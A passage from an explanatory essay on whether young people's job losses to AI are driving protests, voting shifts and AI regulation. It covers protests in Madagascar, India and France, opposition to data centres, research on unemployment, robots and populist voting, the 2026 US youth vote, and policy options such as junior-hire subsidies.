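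Madagascar's protests began over water and electricity cuts. The UN said at least 22 people died in the first days, a figure the government disputed. After an army unit sided with the protesters, President Andry Rajoelina fled and a colonel took over. Official unemployment in Madagascar is very low because, as Cramer says of poor countries generally, few people can afford to go without work. The unemployment rate alone would therefore have suggested less unrest there than in the other two countries.

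### India and France: exams and university places

The Indian protests came closer to being about jobs, because they began with an insult to the unemployed. Chief Justice Surya Kant compared some jobless young people who become activists to cockroaches. Abhijeet Dipke, a 30-year-old Boston University graduate, then founded the Cockroach Janta Party in May 2026. Its name parodies the ruling party's, and its slogan is "Voice of the Lazy & Unemployed".

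The party's five-point manifesto covers judges, deleted voters, seats for women, media owners and politicians who switch parties, but not jobs. One supporter, the lawyer Prashant Bhushan, did call for a legal right to employment or an unemployment allowance, though. AI featured only as a tool that Dipke used to design the party's website and manifesto.

A leaked exam turned the joke into a mass movement. More than 2.27 million people sat the national entrance test for medical and dental degrees on 3 May, and the authorities cancelled it nine days later because many of the questions had circulated beforehand. The movement began a sit-in in Delhi in June and demanded that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign. On 18 July between 10,000 and 50,000 people tried to march on parliament. Police used batons, pellet guns and tear gas, and counted 178 injured, 118 of them from the security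 forces. Pradhan resigned a week later, and the government proposed doubling the maximum prison term for exam cheating to ten years. By October the party had moved on to another cause, the deletion of voters from the electoral roll.

The first protesters in France were high school pupils, who began blocking the entrances to their schools in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Thousands mass in France for high school protests* lists their complaints as missing teachers, overloaded timetables, run-down classrooms and buildings that overheat. By 6 October, when unions and teachers joined them, the government had counted 215 injured students and 715 injured police officers. A 15-year-old had lost a hand, apparently after picking up a police grenade. ABC News' *Protesting pupils blockade French high schools again, testing a weekslong movement* (2026) reports that tens of thousands marched that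 day, and Euronews' *Teen revolt or revolution?* (2026) reports that pupils in Belgium and Italy also protested.

The pupils also criticised Parcoursup, the national platform that matches school leavers with university places. Of their complaints, this was the closest to fear about careers. In *Blocus des lycées* (2026), published by the French youth information service CIDJ, one pupil said that of course they were afraid of Parcoursup and the school-leaving exam, but that they had been afraid before the protests too.

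The government raised its offers in stages:

- On 26 October it promised 15,000 more places in higher education and a replacement for Parcoursup in 2028, according to Yaktu's *Parcoursup évoluera en 2027 avant d’être remplacé en 2028* (2026). The students vowed to go on protesting, and pupils were blocking dozens of schools again on 10 November.
- Two days later the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, confirmed 5,000 extra places, when student organisations were asking for 250,000 (Yaktu's *Lecornu annonce 5 000 places en licence, loin des 250 000 réclamées* (2026)).
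- On 7 December the offer reached 60,000 places over two years and grants for 100,000 more students.

The last offer is about a quarter of what the students had asked for, and it includes only 1,000 new staff, or one for every 60 places. Basta!'s *« Le gouvernement a reculé »* adds that the measures depend on a budget that parliament has not passed, and that Lecornu is preparing to push it through without a vote. Universities will still select their students. Fage, a large student organisation, called for an end to the protests, but most youth groups want to continue.

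The French demand for more university places fits poorly with the view that the protests were a revolt of surplus graduates. By Turchin's reasoning, 60,000 more places would add to the surplus. Young people who believed that AI had made degrees worthless would have little reason to spend an autumn outside locked school gates demanding more university places. The same is true of India's medical candidates, who were competing to enter a profession that people still think is safe.

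Competition for places may be so fierce partly because good jobs are scarce, and protesters' lists of demands can understate that motive. Egyptian protesters in 2011 chanted for the fall of the regime, but most of those polled afterwards said they had come out over living standards or jobs. Similar polls of the recent protesters would be better evidence than their slogans. But youth unemployment in these countries was high long before chatbots, and few of the young people affected were looking for the office jobs that AI threatens.

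### Why some governments fell

Whether a government fell seems to have depended more on what the police and army did than on the original grievance. The authorities conceded the first demand within weeks in Bangladesh and within hours in Nepal, but by then they had killed people, and the crowds wanted the leaders gone. In all three countries where the government fell, the army stopped protecting it. Morocco's security forces stayed loyal, and the protesters there said they had no quarrel with the king.

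A hiring freeze caused by AI might therefore contribute to a protest that starts over something else, such as a police shooting. It would give people free time and a reason to be angry, even if nobody in the crowd mentioned AI.

The concessions in these countries closely follow the protesters' demands: lower job quotas in Bangladesh, restored internet access in Nepal, hospital spending in Morocco, and harsher penalties for leaking exams in India. None of them concerned AI. Jobless graduates who marched against corruption would probably get a new anti-corruption law or a new government, while AI policy stayed the same.

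### Protests against data centres

Protests against AI itself are a separate movement involving different people. The largest part is local opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes in the United States, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states between May 2024 and March 2025. They had helped to block projects worth $18 billion and delay others worth $46 billion. In the following three months, projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed. These sums overstate what opponents have stopped for good, because they are the developers' announced budgets and include delays that may last only a few months. The news outlet Heatmap, using a stricter measure, counted at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

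Most opponents of data centres are residents, such as homeowners, farmers and environmental campaigners, and many are conservatives. In Data Center Watch's first count, about 55% of the elected officials who had publicly opposed projects were Republicans. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, heavy use of water, noise, and the loss of farmland. When they mention jobs, they usually complain that a data centre employs few people once it is built. Construction unions often support the projects because the building work is well paid.

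The people who have done the most to obstruct AI so far have mostly not lost work to it. Unlike jobless graduates, they can also object at a planning hearing, where a town council can refuse the project.

### Marches, hunger strikes and attacks

Protests against AI companies have been much smaller. In June 2025 a few dozen members of PauseAI, a group that wants to stop companies developing the most powerful systems, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. That September, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that lasted about a month, and others fasted outside DeepMind. A march through London's technology district in February 2026 drew a few hundred people, whose concerns ranged from low-quality AI content to killer robots. The organisers worry mainly about human extinction, and many know a good deal about the technology.

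Violence has involved very few people, and the known motives are not about work. The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home was apparently over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and the one on an Indianapolis councillor's house was apparently over a data centre. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat that it linked to a person once involved with Stop AI, a protest group. The Los Angeles crowd that burned several driverless taxis in June 2025 was protesting against immigration raids, and the taxis, which belonged to Google's sister company Waymo, were an easy target.

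### When jobs are the reason

The people who have protested against AI over their jobs were mostly experienced workers with a union. Video game performers in the American actors' union struck for nearly a year from July 2024, mainly to stop studios from copying their voices and movements with AI without consent, and they won rules on consent and pay. About 45,000 American dockworkers walked out for three days in October 2024 over pay and automated cranes, an older technology than generative AI, and their next contract limited automation. Both groups could stop work their employers needed, and both got restrictions without a new law.

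Graduates who have never been hired cannot strike, and their most visible protest against AI in the United States so far has been booing commencement speakers.

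## How do workers threatened by automation vote?

Unemployed young people and their parents can vote, and election results are the best data on how people in rich democracies react when they lose work or fear losing it. Most studies of unemployment and industrial robots find that both help parties outside the mainstream. Studies of AI have produced conflicting results, probably because few people had lost work to AI when researchers collected the data.

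### Unemployment after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis put millions of Europeans out of work, but some countries suffered much more than others. Greek unemployment rose from 9% in 2007 to 27% in 2013, while German unemployment soon returned to its old level. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) used these differences to estimate how unemployment affects voting. It matched unemployment rates with national election results from 2000 to 2017 in 225 regions of 26 countries. It sorted parties outside the mainstream into four overlapping types: radical left, far right, populist, and Eurosceptic or separatist. Populist parties, which can be left-wing or right-wing, present politics as a conflict between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. The four types' combined share of the vote in the average region rose from 25% before the crisis to 32%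 after it.

The study compares each region with itself over time and allows for trends common to all of Europe. When a region's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, the vote share of populist parties there rose by about one point. In southern Europe, radical-left parties such as Podemos and Syriza gained votes as unemployment rose, but in the former communist countries the radical left lost votes.

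Votes followed the change in unemployment rather than its level. Votes swung in a region where unemployment went from 5% to 15%, but not much in one where a fifth of workers had been jobless for decades, as Gurr's theory of relative deprivation would predict. In the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, the rise in unemployment between 2007 and 2015 predicted the vote to leave across 379 districts, but the level in 2015 did not.

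To check that unemployment caused the change in voting, Algan and colleagues used the share of construction in each region's economy before the crisis as an instrument. Regions that had built a great deal lost more jobs when the property bubble burst. Using only the unemployment predicted by the construction share, they estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment raised the vote for parties outside the mainstream by two to four points. This may be larger than the simpler one-for-one estimate because random error in official unemployment rates shrinks the simpler one. The burst bubble may also have angered people in other ways, for example by leaving them with debts larger than the value of their homes, in which case the instrument overstates the effect of unemployment. Algan and colleagues found no sign that immigration or education explains the result, but they concede that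 the instrument is imperfect, so the one-for-one estimate is safer.

The estimate also depends on the worst-hit regions. Without the quarter of regions where unemployment rose most, the effect falls to about half a point of votes per point of unemployment, which could be due to chance. In the middle AI scenario from Anthropic's economists, unemployment rises by 0.8 points by 2030. If the populist vote rises one for one with unemployment, populists would gain less than one point. In the economists' extreme scenario, unemployment rises by 8 points, and 8 more points for populists would change the government in many European countries. A hiring freeze confined to beginners would be a small shock, and the evidence is weakest for small shocks.

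Lower turnout might explain some of the rise in the protest vote, but probably not most of it. Algan and colleagues found that a five-point rise in unemployment cut turnout by about 2.5 points. Suppose 70 of every 100 registered voters used to vote, and a quarter of them, 17.5, chose parties outside the mainstream. If 2.5 mainstream voters stop voting, the share of those parties rises from 25% to 26% (17.5 out of 67.5), even though they gain no votes. The main estimate predicts a rise of five points, so most of the gain must come from people who changed their vote or started voting.

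Unemployment also lowered trust in politicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in national parliaments fell from 0.45 to 0.42 across Europe. In the south, trust in the European Parliament fell from 0.51 to 0.37. People's trust in one another hardly changed, and their trust in the police rose slightly. People seem to have blamed those in charge of the economy rather than authority in general.

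The link between unemployment and distrust was weaker among graduates than among people without a degree. Young people suffered more from unemployment, but older generations lost more trust, and the link between unemployment and votes was somewhat stronger among them. This age difference supports Hall's argument that a jobless graduate's parents matter more at the polls than she does. It also means that most of the effect on votes could come from people whose own jobs are safe.

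### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI than a financial crisis, because they replace workers while output grows. In a 2021 study, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig examined votes in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, meaning nationalist parties that want less immigration and tougher action against crime and disorder. The result held after they controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and exposure to foreign trade.

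Their measure of exposure is the most useful part for thinking about graduates. Anelli and his colleagues estimated which jobs people would have held before the robots came, based on their schooling, age, sex and region. Most researchers instead score people by their current job, so a man who lost an assembly-line job to a robot and now drives a van would count as safe. Suppose people with his background had a 40% chance of factory work, which scores 0.8 for how easily a machine can do it, and a 60% chance of service work, which scores 0.3. His score is 0.32 plus 0.18, or 0.5. They then multiplied that score by the pace at which his country was installing robots that year.

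A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café presents the same problem as the van driver. Any study that measures the threat from AI by her current job will classify her as not threatened.

Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in local areas of the United States where firms had adopted more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect would have been enough to change the result.

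People who lose out to machines may vote for parties that mainly talk about immigrants because threats of any kind make some people want strong leaders and traditional rules. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) describes this psychological explanation as the usual one. The American survey by Baccini and colleagues suggested that it is also easier to be angry with foreigners than with a machine. If workers react to AI in the same way, their votes could transform immigration policy without changing AI policy.

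### AI exposure and party choice

Padilla's *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports the findings closest to those on robots. It uses European Social Survey interviews from 26 countries and scores each occupation by how far its tasks overlap with the capabilities described in AI patents. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. Padilla found that two attitudes linked exposure to this support, as exposed workers were more likely to blame migration for their troubles and trusted politicians less.

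Those steps are hard to establish from interviews that ask about everything at once. Someone who already supports the radical right will blame migration for many things, including worries about work, so the support could come before the blame.

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found nearly the opposite in Western Europe. Workers in occupations exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. He argues that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. People who expect to earn more have less reason to support parties that promise to tax high earners or pay larger benefits, and many populist right parties now promise larger benefits.

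Knotz instead studied whether people felt threatened, using a 2022 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 27 OECD countries. The survey asked how likely they thought it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job or job opportunities within five years. About a third of graduates thought this was likely, as did a similar share of people without degrees. Graduates who felt replaceable were about three percentage points more likely than other graduates to say they would vote for the populist or radical right. They were also about two points less likely to support left parties, though that difference could be due to chance. Among people without degrees, feeling replaceable made no clear difference to support for the populist right.

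This is the only one of these studies specifically about threatened graduates. If a third of graduates feel replaceable and this raises their support for the populist right by three points, support among all graduates rises by one point. Where graduates cast 40% of the votes, that adds 0.4 points to the populist right's national vote, or 1.2 points if every graduate felt replaceable. These estimates assume that feeling replaceable causes the vote. But people with a gloomy view of the world may both expect to lose their jobs and prefer populists, and a single survey cannot rule that out. Classifying the parties was also difficult, especially the American Republicans, whom Knotz counted as populist right, but the result hardly changed when he left out the United States.

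Knotz also tested whether these graduates moved to the populist right because they wanted more generous benefits, which some of those parties offer. That explained only a small part of the shift. He suspects that a preference for authority explains more, but the survey did not measure it.

### The American counties

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares US counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It measures how much the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew in each occupation and county, and weights occupations by their local employment in about 2009. Using old employment figures helps rule out the possibility that AI hiring itself changed the weights.

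An increase of one standard deviation in AI hiring, or about one more AI job in every thousand vacancies, raised the Democrats' vote share by 3.4 points. The gain was about five points in Republican-leaning counties and two in Democratic strongholds. Antoniades and colleagues say that AI hiring improved the local economy, which led moderate voters to reward the party in the White House, and that it attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

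An effect of 3.4 points is very large for one job advertisement in a thousand. AI hiring may partly reflect something else about those counties, such as a university or a growing technology industry, although the result held after controlling for robots, Chinese imports, the pandemic and other local conditions. The Democrats also held the presidency in 2024, so the study cannot fully distinguish a gain for the left from a gain for the incumbent party. If voters were rewarding the incumbent party, AI hiring should help the Republican candidate in 2028.

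This study's main limitation is that it measures where employers want people who can work with AI. It provides little evidence about the votes of people whom AI has shut out of work, who may live in the same counties. A county that gained 500 machine-learning jobs and lost 500 junior copywriting jobs would count as a place where AI was creating work.

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) uses Anthropic's data on which tasks people hand over to Claude to estimate where jobs are most exposed to AI. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 hold three-quarters of the group's population. They include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Boulder. Muro and colleagues stress that this pattern reflects where office workers live and does not show that AI changed anyone's vote.

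Most of the people an AI shock would hurt live in places that Democrats already win easily, so their anger would change few general election results. It could, however, decide Democratic primaries there, and through them what the party says about AI. The main exceptions are Arizona and Georgia, which are swing states and among the 15 most exposed states.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the studies side by side.

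| Study | What it measures | Where and when | What went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algan and colleagues | Rising regional unemployment | 26 European countries, 2000–17 | More votes for populists |
| Anelli, Colantone and Stanig | Robots in the jobs people would once have had | 13 western European countries, 1999–2015 | More support for the radical right |
| Padilla | Overlap between AI patents and a job's tasks | 26 European countries, 2016–22 | More support for the radical right |
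| Knotz | Fear of losing one's job to technology | 27 OECD countries, late 2022 | Among graduates, more support for the populist right |
| Lall | AI exposure of a person's occupation | Western Europe | Less support for the left and the populist right |
| Antoniades and colleagues | Growth in AI job advertisements | US counties, 2020–24 | More votes for Democrats |

In the top four rows, people were losing work, feared losing it, or may have had reason to fear this. In the bottom two, AI mostly benefited the people or places studied. The simplest interpretation is that voters respond to how they expect AI to affect them, and that exposure alone does not determine what they expect.

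On that reading, Lall and Knotz can both be right. Suppose 100 people work in exposed occupations. Seventy expect to gain from AI, and 8% of them support the populist right. The other 30 expect to lose, and 15% of them support it. Support among all 100 is then about 10%. If support is 12% among people in less exposed jobs, exposure is associated with less support for the populist right, as Lall found, while fear is associated with more, as Knotz found. If the number who expect to lose rises to 60 and the rate of support within each group stays the same, support among all 100 rises to just over 12%, and Lall's result reverses.

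Padilla's and Lall's findings are harder to reconcile, since both score occupations. They may differ partly because the scores are built differently. AI patents cover image recognition and machine control as well as language, so a patent-based score could count more technicians and machine operators as exposed than a score based on what chatbots do. The countries differ too. A sample of 26 has to include much of eastern Europe, and in Hungary and Poland, parties that many scholars class as radical right governed for most of the period, so a vote for them was hardly a protest against the government.

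Two of the surveys were also too early to record how people reacted to a technology that writes and programs. Padilla's interviews come from three rounds held between 2016 and 2022, and the survey Knotz used ended just before ChatGPT came out. Antoniades and colleagues cover the technology's first two years, but they say there was no systematic evidence of widespread job loss in that time.

Studies that score people by their current occupation also miss those who could not get into an exposed one, a weakness that Anelli and his colleagues set out to fix. American payroll records show that experienced workers in exposed occupations have so far kept their jobs. These studies count them as exposed, though they have good reason to be content. A 23-year-old who could not get in has another job or none, so the studies do not capture her exposure. Knotz's question about "job opportunities" at least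 lets her say that she feels threatened. A better test would score young people by the work that graduates of their course used to find.

### What a bad start does to later politics

People form many of their lasting political views between about 18 and 25, which psychologists call the impressionable years. In *Growing up in a Recession* (2014), the economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo studied whether a recession at that age has lasting effects. They used American surveys from 1972 to 2010 and compared regions and years that recessions hit more or less hard. People who had lived through a recession when young were more likely to think that success in life depends on luck rather than effort. They also wanted more redistribution and tended to vote for the left. The effect on beliefs lasted for many years, and data from 37 countries showed a similar pattern.

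European evidence is less favourable to the left. *Past Exposure to Macroeconomic Shocks and Populist Attitudes in Europe* (Gavresi and Litina, 2021) found that people who went through an economic shock between 18 and 25 were later more likely to vote for populist parties and trusted national and European institutions less. They also reacted less strongly than others to a new crisis, perhaps because they had seen one before. The European and American results are compatible, since Americans who want more redistribution have one large party to vote for, while Europeans can choose among several, some of them populist.

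By contrast, the German panel study *Off to a Bad Start*, by Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff, found that unemployment early in adult life left people permanently less interested in politics, which seems to make them unlikely recruits for any party. But the studies describe different people. Recession research averages over everyone who was young in a bad year, most of whom had jobs even in a severe recession, while the German study follows those who did not. A hiring freeze could therefore push a generation as a whole towards redistribution or populism while the people it hurt most stopped voting. Campaigners for jobless graduates would then depend on the votes of classmates who had found work.

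It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A young person who can't find work in a jobless boom like the one Hall imagines would see other people getting rich, which might strengthen the belief in luck. But a hiring freeze in office work might not feel like a slump to the many young people who never wanted an office job.

### Young Americans in 2024 and 2026

In the 2024 presidential election, voters under 30 split almost evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, according to Swenson, Rankin and Thomson-DeVeaux (2026), in *Young voters overwhelmingly backed Democrats this year*. In the November 2026 midterms, about three-quarters of voters under 30 backed a Democrat for the House of Representatives. This swing looks like the closest thing to a youth revolt at the polls in any rich democracy.

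Estimates of young voters' swing toward Democrats between 2024 and 2026 depend on the survey used. *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* (2026), by CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, relies on a survey in which House Democrats won 66% of the youth vote and Republicans 31%, a lead of 35 points. In the early exit polls, the split was 73% to 25%, a lead of 48 points, according to Deckman's *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (2026). For 2024, CIRCLE reports a 4-point lead for Harris in one data set and a 14-point lead for House Democrats in another. The swing was therefore between 21 points and more than 40. Deckman expects firmer figures next spring, when the Pew Research Center publishes a study that checks who voted.

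Either lead is about as large as the Democrats' lead among young voters in 2018, which was also a midterm during a Trump presidency. Compared with 2018, 2026 looks like a return to normal after an unusual 2024.

Young people also influence elections less than the swing suggests, because so few of them vote. *Economic anxiety, political doubts shape young Americans' midterm choices* (Yang and Xu, 2026) reports that 33% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they would definitely vote in a Harvard poll taken a month before the election, down from 40% before the 2018 and 2022 midterms. CIRCLE estimates that 27% voted, the same as its early estimate for 2022, so turnout did not fall with enthusiasm. Of every 100 young Americans who could vote, about 18 chose a Democrat, 8 chose a Republican, and 73 did not vote.

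They cast 11% of all votes. If the Democrats' lead among them grew from 14 points to 35, that added about 2.3 points (11% of 21) to the party's national margin, enough to decide close seats. Voters aged 30 to 44 also favoured Democrats, by a smaller margin, and even voters over 65 favoured them.

### Was it about jobs or AI?

CIRCLE reports that 52% of young voters put "the economy and jobs" among the country's top three issues. Health care came next (42%), followed by the war in Iran (27%), immigration (26%), education (21%) and climate change (20%). AI was not among the issues that more than a fifth chose. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that Americans of all ages put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI in a separate national survey just before the election.

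The answer "the economy and jobs" combines prices and work, so it cannot show how many young people based their vote on being unable to find a job. Other evidence suggests that prices mattered more. Swenson and colleagues found that voters under 30 were more likely than older ones to call the cost of living crucial to their vote. The young people they interviewed talked about the war and about holding several jobs to get by. However, one campaigner in Michigan recalled a man who could not find work and was angry that Trump kept saying the economy was doing well.

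Official figures point the same way. The unemployment rate for Americans aged 16 to 24 fell in the year to July 2026, and the vote swung anyway. In the European regions that Algan and colleagues studied, votes moved when unemployment rose. A graduate hiring freeze can hide behind a falling rate, but then the swing should have been largest among graduates and students. It was not obviously so:

- Students and young people who were not studying voted almost identically, 66% to 29% and 66% to 31%.
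- Young people with at least some college education favoured Democrats by 42 points and those with no more than a high school diploma by 24, according to Fortune's *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026). But CIRCLE's *2026 election* (2026) reports that young people without a college education had backed Trump in 2024, so they must have swung by more than 24 points.
- Young Latino men went from a two-point lead for Trump to a 37-point lead for the Democrats, and young white men from a 28-point lead for Trump to an 11-point lead for the Democrats.

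Money troubles affected the vote, but not enough to explain the swing. Among young voters who said they were falling behind financially, 73% chose a Democrat, compared with 64% of those holding steady and 51% of those getting ahead. But only 29% said they were falling behind. If all of them had voted like those holding steady, the Democrats' share would have dropped by less than three points. In other research, CIRCLE finds that young people who are struggling financially are less likely to think voting matters and less likely to vote, which agrees with the German evidence on early unemployment.

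AI did play some part, mostly through data centres. Some young voters told Swenson and colleagues that projects coming to their own communities had influenced them, and exit polls found that large majorities of voters of all ages opposed having a data centre nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The local campaigns show that this opposition has little to do with losing work to AI.

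The most common motive, opposing Trump, had little to do with either. About six in ten voters under 30 gave it as one reason for their vote. The share of voters under 30 who thought he was a strong leader fell from half in 2024 to a quarter in 2026. They had turned against the party in power in two elections in a row, first the Democrats and then the Republicans, but had not come to like the winners. In the Harvard poll, 66% of registered young voters disapproved of the Democrats in Congress, and 74% disapproved of the Republicans.

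An economic shock could therefore move these voters again, in either direction. John Della Volpe, who runs the Harvard poll, calls them "up for grabs". Dakota Hall, who heads a progressive youth organisation, thinks they could swing back to the right by 2028 unless the new Congress brings down the cost of living, regulates AI and deals with corruption.

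## Three views of what anger over jobs would do to AI regulation

The last claim in the chain is that protest or votes change AI policy. A government facing many people angry about jobs will probably do something, but people who follow AI policy disagree about what. Some campaigners hope the anger will build public support for rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, expects it to produce measures that sound tough but open up few jobs. A study of China suggests that governments may also buy AI to police angry people.

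### A mass constituency for severe-risk rules

AI safety advocates, who campaign for rules on severe risks, have mostly tried to persuade officials and executives in private. A march they held in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In the same article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the safety cause will never match the industry's money unless it allies with larger groups. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, calls such issues "side roads" to his destination.

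The argument for a coalition is partly about vote counts. Suppose 20 members of a 100-seat legislature would vote for severe-risk rules and another 40 would vote to protect jobs. Neither group has a majority, but a bill that combined the two would pass with 60 votes.

Such a coalition already exists on paper. *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (Hardin, 2026) describes how unions, faith groups, conservative broadcasters and progressive campaigners met in New Orleans to ratify a joint text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several parents' groups, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its only demands on work are shared prosperity and democratic consent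 to major changes. The unions therefore backed a ban aimed at severe risks without a specific promise on jobs in return, though signing a declaration requires little of them.

The coalition's best result so far was blocking a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in 2025 after a campaign in which Bannon was prominent. The coalition has had less success in passing laws. SAG-AFTRA supported a Californian bill on severe AI risks in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

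Safety advocates could also lose out under this arithmetic. The 40 members who want to protect jobs need only 11 more votes, and they may win them more easily by adding a clause on children and chatbots than by fighting AI companies over superintelligence. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht warns that more popular causes would capture the movement in this way, and that politicians could satisfy voters who want "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing about catastrophe. He adds that a mass movement has to keep the same demands for years, while the right severe-risk rules change with the technology. Road safety campaigners can point to falling deaths when they change their demands, but AI safety campaigners could not show that the risk of catastrophe had fallen.

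The two groups may also want different things. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from before the 2026 midterms, Leicht predicted that 10% unemployment would lead to a pause on deploying AI, not on developing it. AI companies could then keep building stronger models and using them internally, where safety advocates most fear theft or loss of control. However, he also thinks a pause would probably crash investment in AI, which weakens this objection because companies with less money would develop models more slowly.

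McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will shape what it passes. Transformer adds that extinction already ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so safety advocates have little popular support to lose. But they have some influence with officials. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models passed without a mass movement behind it.

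An experiment suggests that warnings about jobs change opinions more easily than they produce action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and robots would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic or balanced statement, and a control group read none.

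In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one, but about 3% did. Most of those who signed chose the petition for both promoting AI and protecting workers. Two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies people wanted.

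People whom AI has shut out of work might react more strongly than people who only read a statement. The statements did polarise opinion more among NEETs, although this was one of many subgroups the researchers tested. Even 3% of a population is a lot of people, and Battiston and colleagues calculate that it would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States.

If McCoy is right, unions will go on lobbying for severe-risk clauses after winning their own clauses, and negotiators will keep the severe-risk clauses when they look for something to drop. Severe-risk laws should also pass sooner in places where more people fear for their jobs.

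### Popular measures that open few jobs

Leicht agrees that jobs could dominate the politics of AI. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025), he argues that people notice and care a great deal when someone close to them loses work, and that politicians know how to campaign on job losses. Issues with no obvious link to jobs, such as rules on severe risks, would then get less attention. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, in January 2025, reporters repeatedly asked about jobs.

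*AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy* (2025) predicts that politicians will want a bill before anyone has a good one. It finds fault with each of the usual proposals. A universal basic income would give people money but not purpose or bargaining power, and most Americans opposed it in 2020. Sam Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of computing power would mean little to most voters. Without better ideas, politicians would present policies they already wanted as responses to AI job losses. Allies of the unions would propose limits on automation like those at American ports, opponents of monopoly would propose breaking up technology companies, and supporters of tariffs would propose more tariffs.

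Even an opportunistic proposal can create jobs, so each needs checking against the choice an employer faces. Suppose a firm can pay $30,000 a year for AI agents to do a beginner's work, or hire a beginner for $80,000 and spend $10,000 on AI tools for them. It values the training at $40,000, because the beginner may stay and become useful. Hiring then costs a net $50,000, or $20,000 more than using agents, so the firm hires nobody. The table shows how different measures would change that gap.

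| Measure | Effect on the gap | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new data centres | Narrows it only if computing becomes scarce and AI dearer | People living near planned sites |
| 50% tax on AI use | Narrows it to $10,000 | The treasury |
| Rule that a licensed professional must approve AI's work | Little change, since trainees cannot give approval | Licensed professionals |
| Stronger protection against dismissal | Widens it, since a bad hire costs more | Current staff |
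| $20,000 subsidy for each junior hire | Closes it | Beginners and their employers |
| Universal basic income | No direct change | People without work |
| 32-hour week | Unclear, since firms could fill the lost hours with people or AI | Current staff |

A 50% tax raises the cost of the agents to $45,000, but it also raises that of the beginner's own tools to $15,000, so the tax would have to reach 100% to close the gap. Leicht objects to taxes on AI use because they also penalise firms that keep their staff and give them AI. He thinks legal protection for particular professions would eventually fail too, as customers turn to cheap AI services that offer almost the same thing. He also blames strong job protection for making German firms reluctant to hire and slow to change.

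His own preference, which he tentatively calls the least bad option, is a subsidy for hiring juniors, funded by a tax on company profits. He reasons that each firm saves money by not training beginners and hopes to hire people others have trained. In the example, the training may be worth $40,000 to the firm but $70,000 to the economy, because trained people often move to other employers. Hiring the beginner would then cost the economy a net $20,000, which is less than the agents would cost.

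A subsidy wastes some money on people firms would have hired anyway. If firms would hire 80 juniors without a $20,000 subsidy and 100 with it, the government spends $2 million for 20 extra jobs, or $100,000 each. Leicht also admits that the subsidy might be a "bridge to nowhere" if AI later does the senior jobs too, though he thinks the system for paying it could then support a jobs guarantee.

A ban on new data centres is the most visible measure, but it does the least for people looking for their first job, because existing centres keep running and firms can rent computing from elsewhere. Interconnected's *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* says the ban is popular because local politicians can stop a data centre once they are elected. They have no such power over a bank's graduate recruitment.

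Supporters of a ban answer that they want it as a bargaining tool. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage people have to win democratic control of AI. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban new data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. This is a good argument for a national ban, which would hurt AI companies enough to make them bargain, but a town's ban may only send the developer to the next county. The companies that build data centres are also usually not the ones that have stopped hiring trainees, so Congress would still have to decide what to demand of the employers that have.

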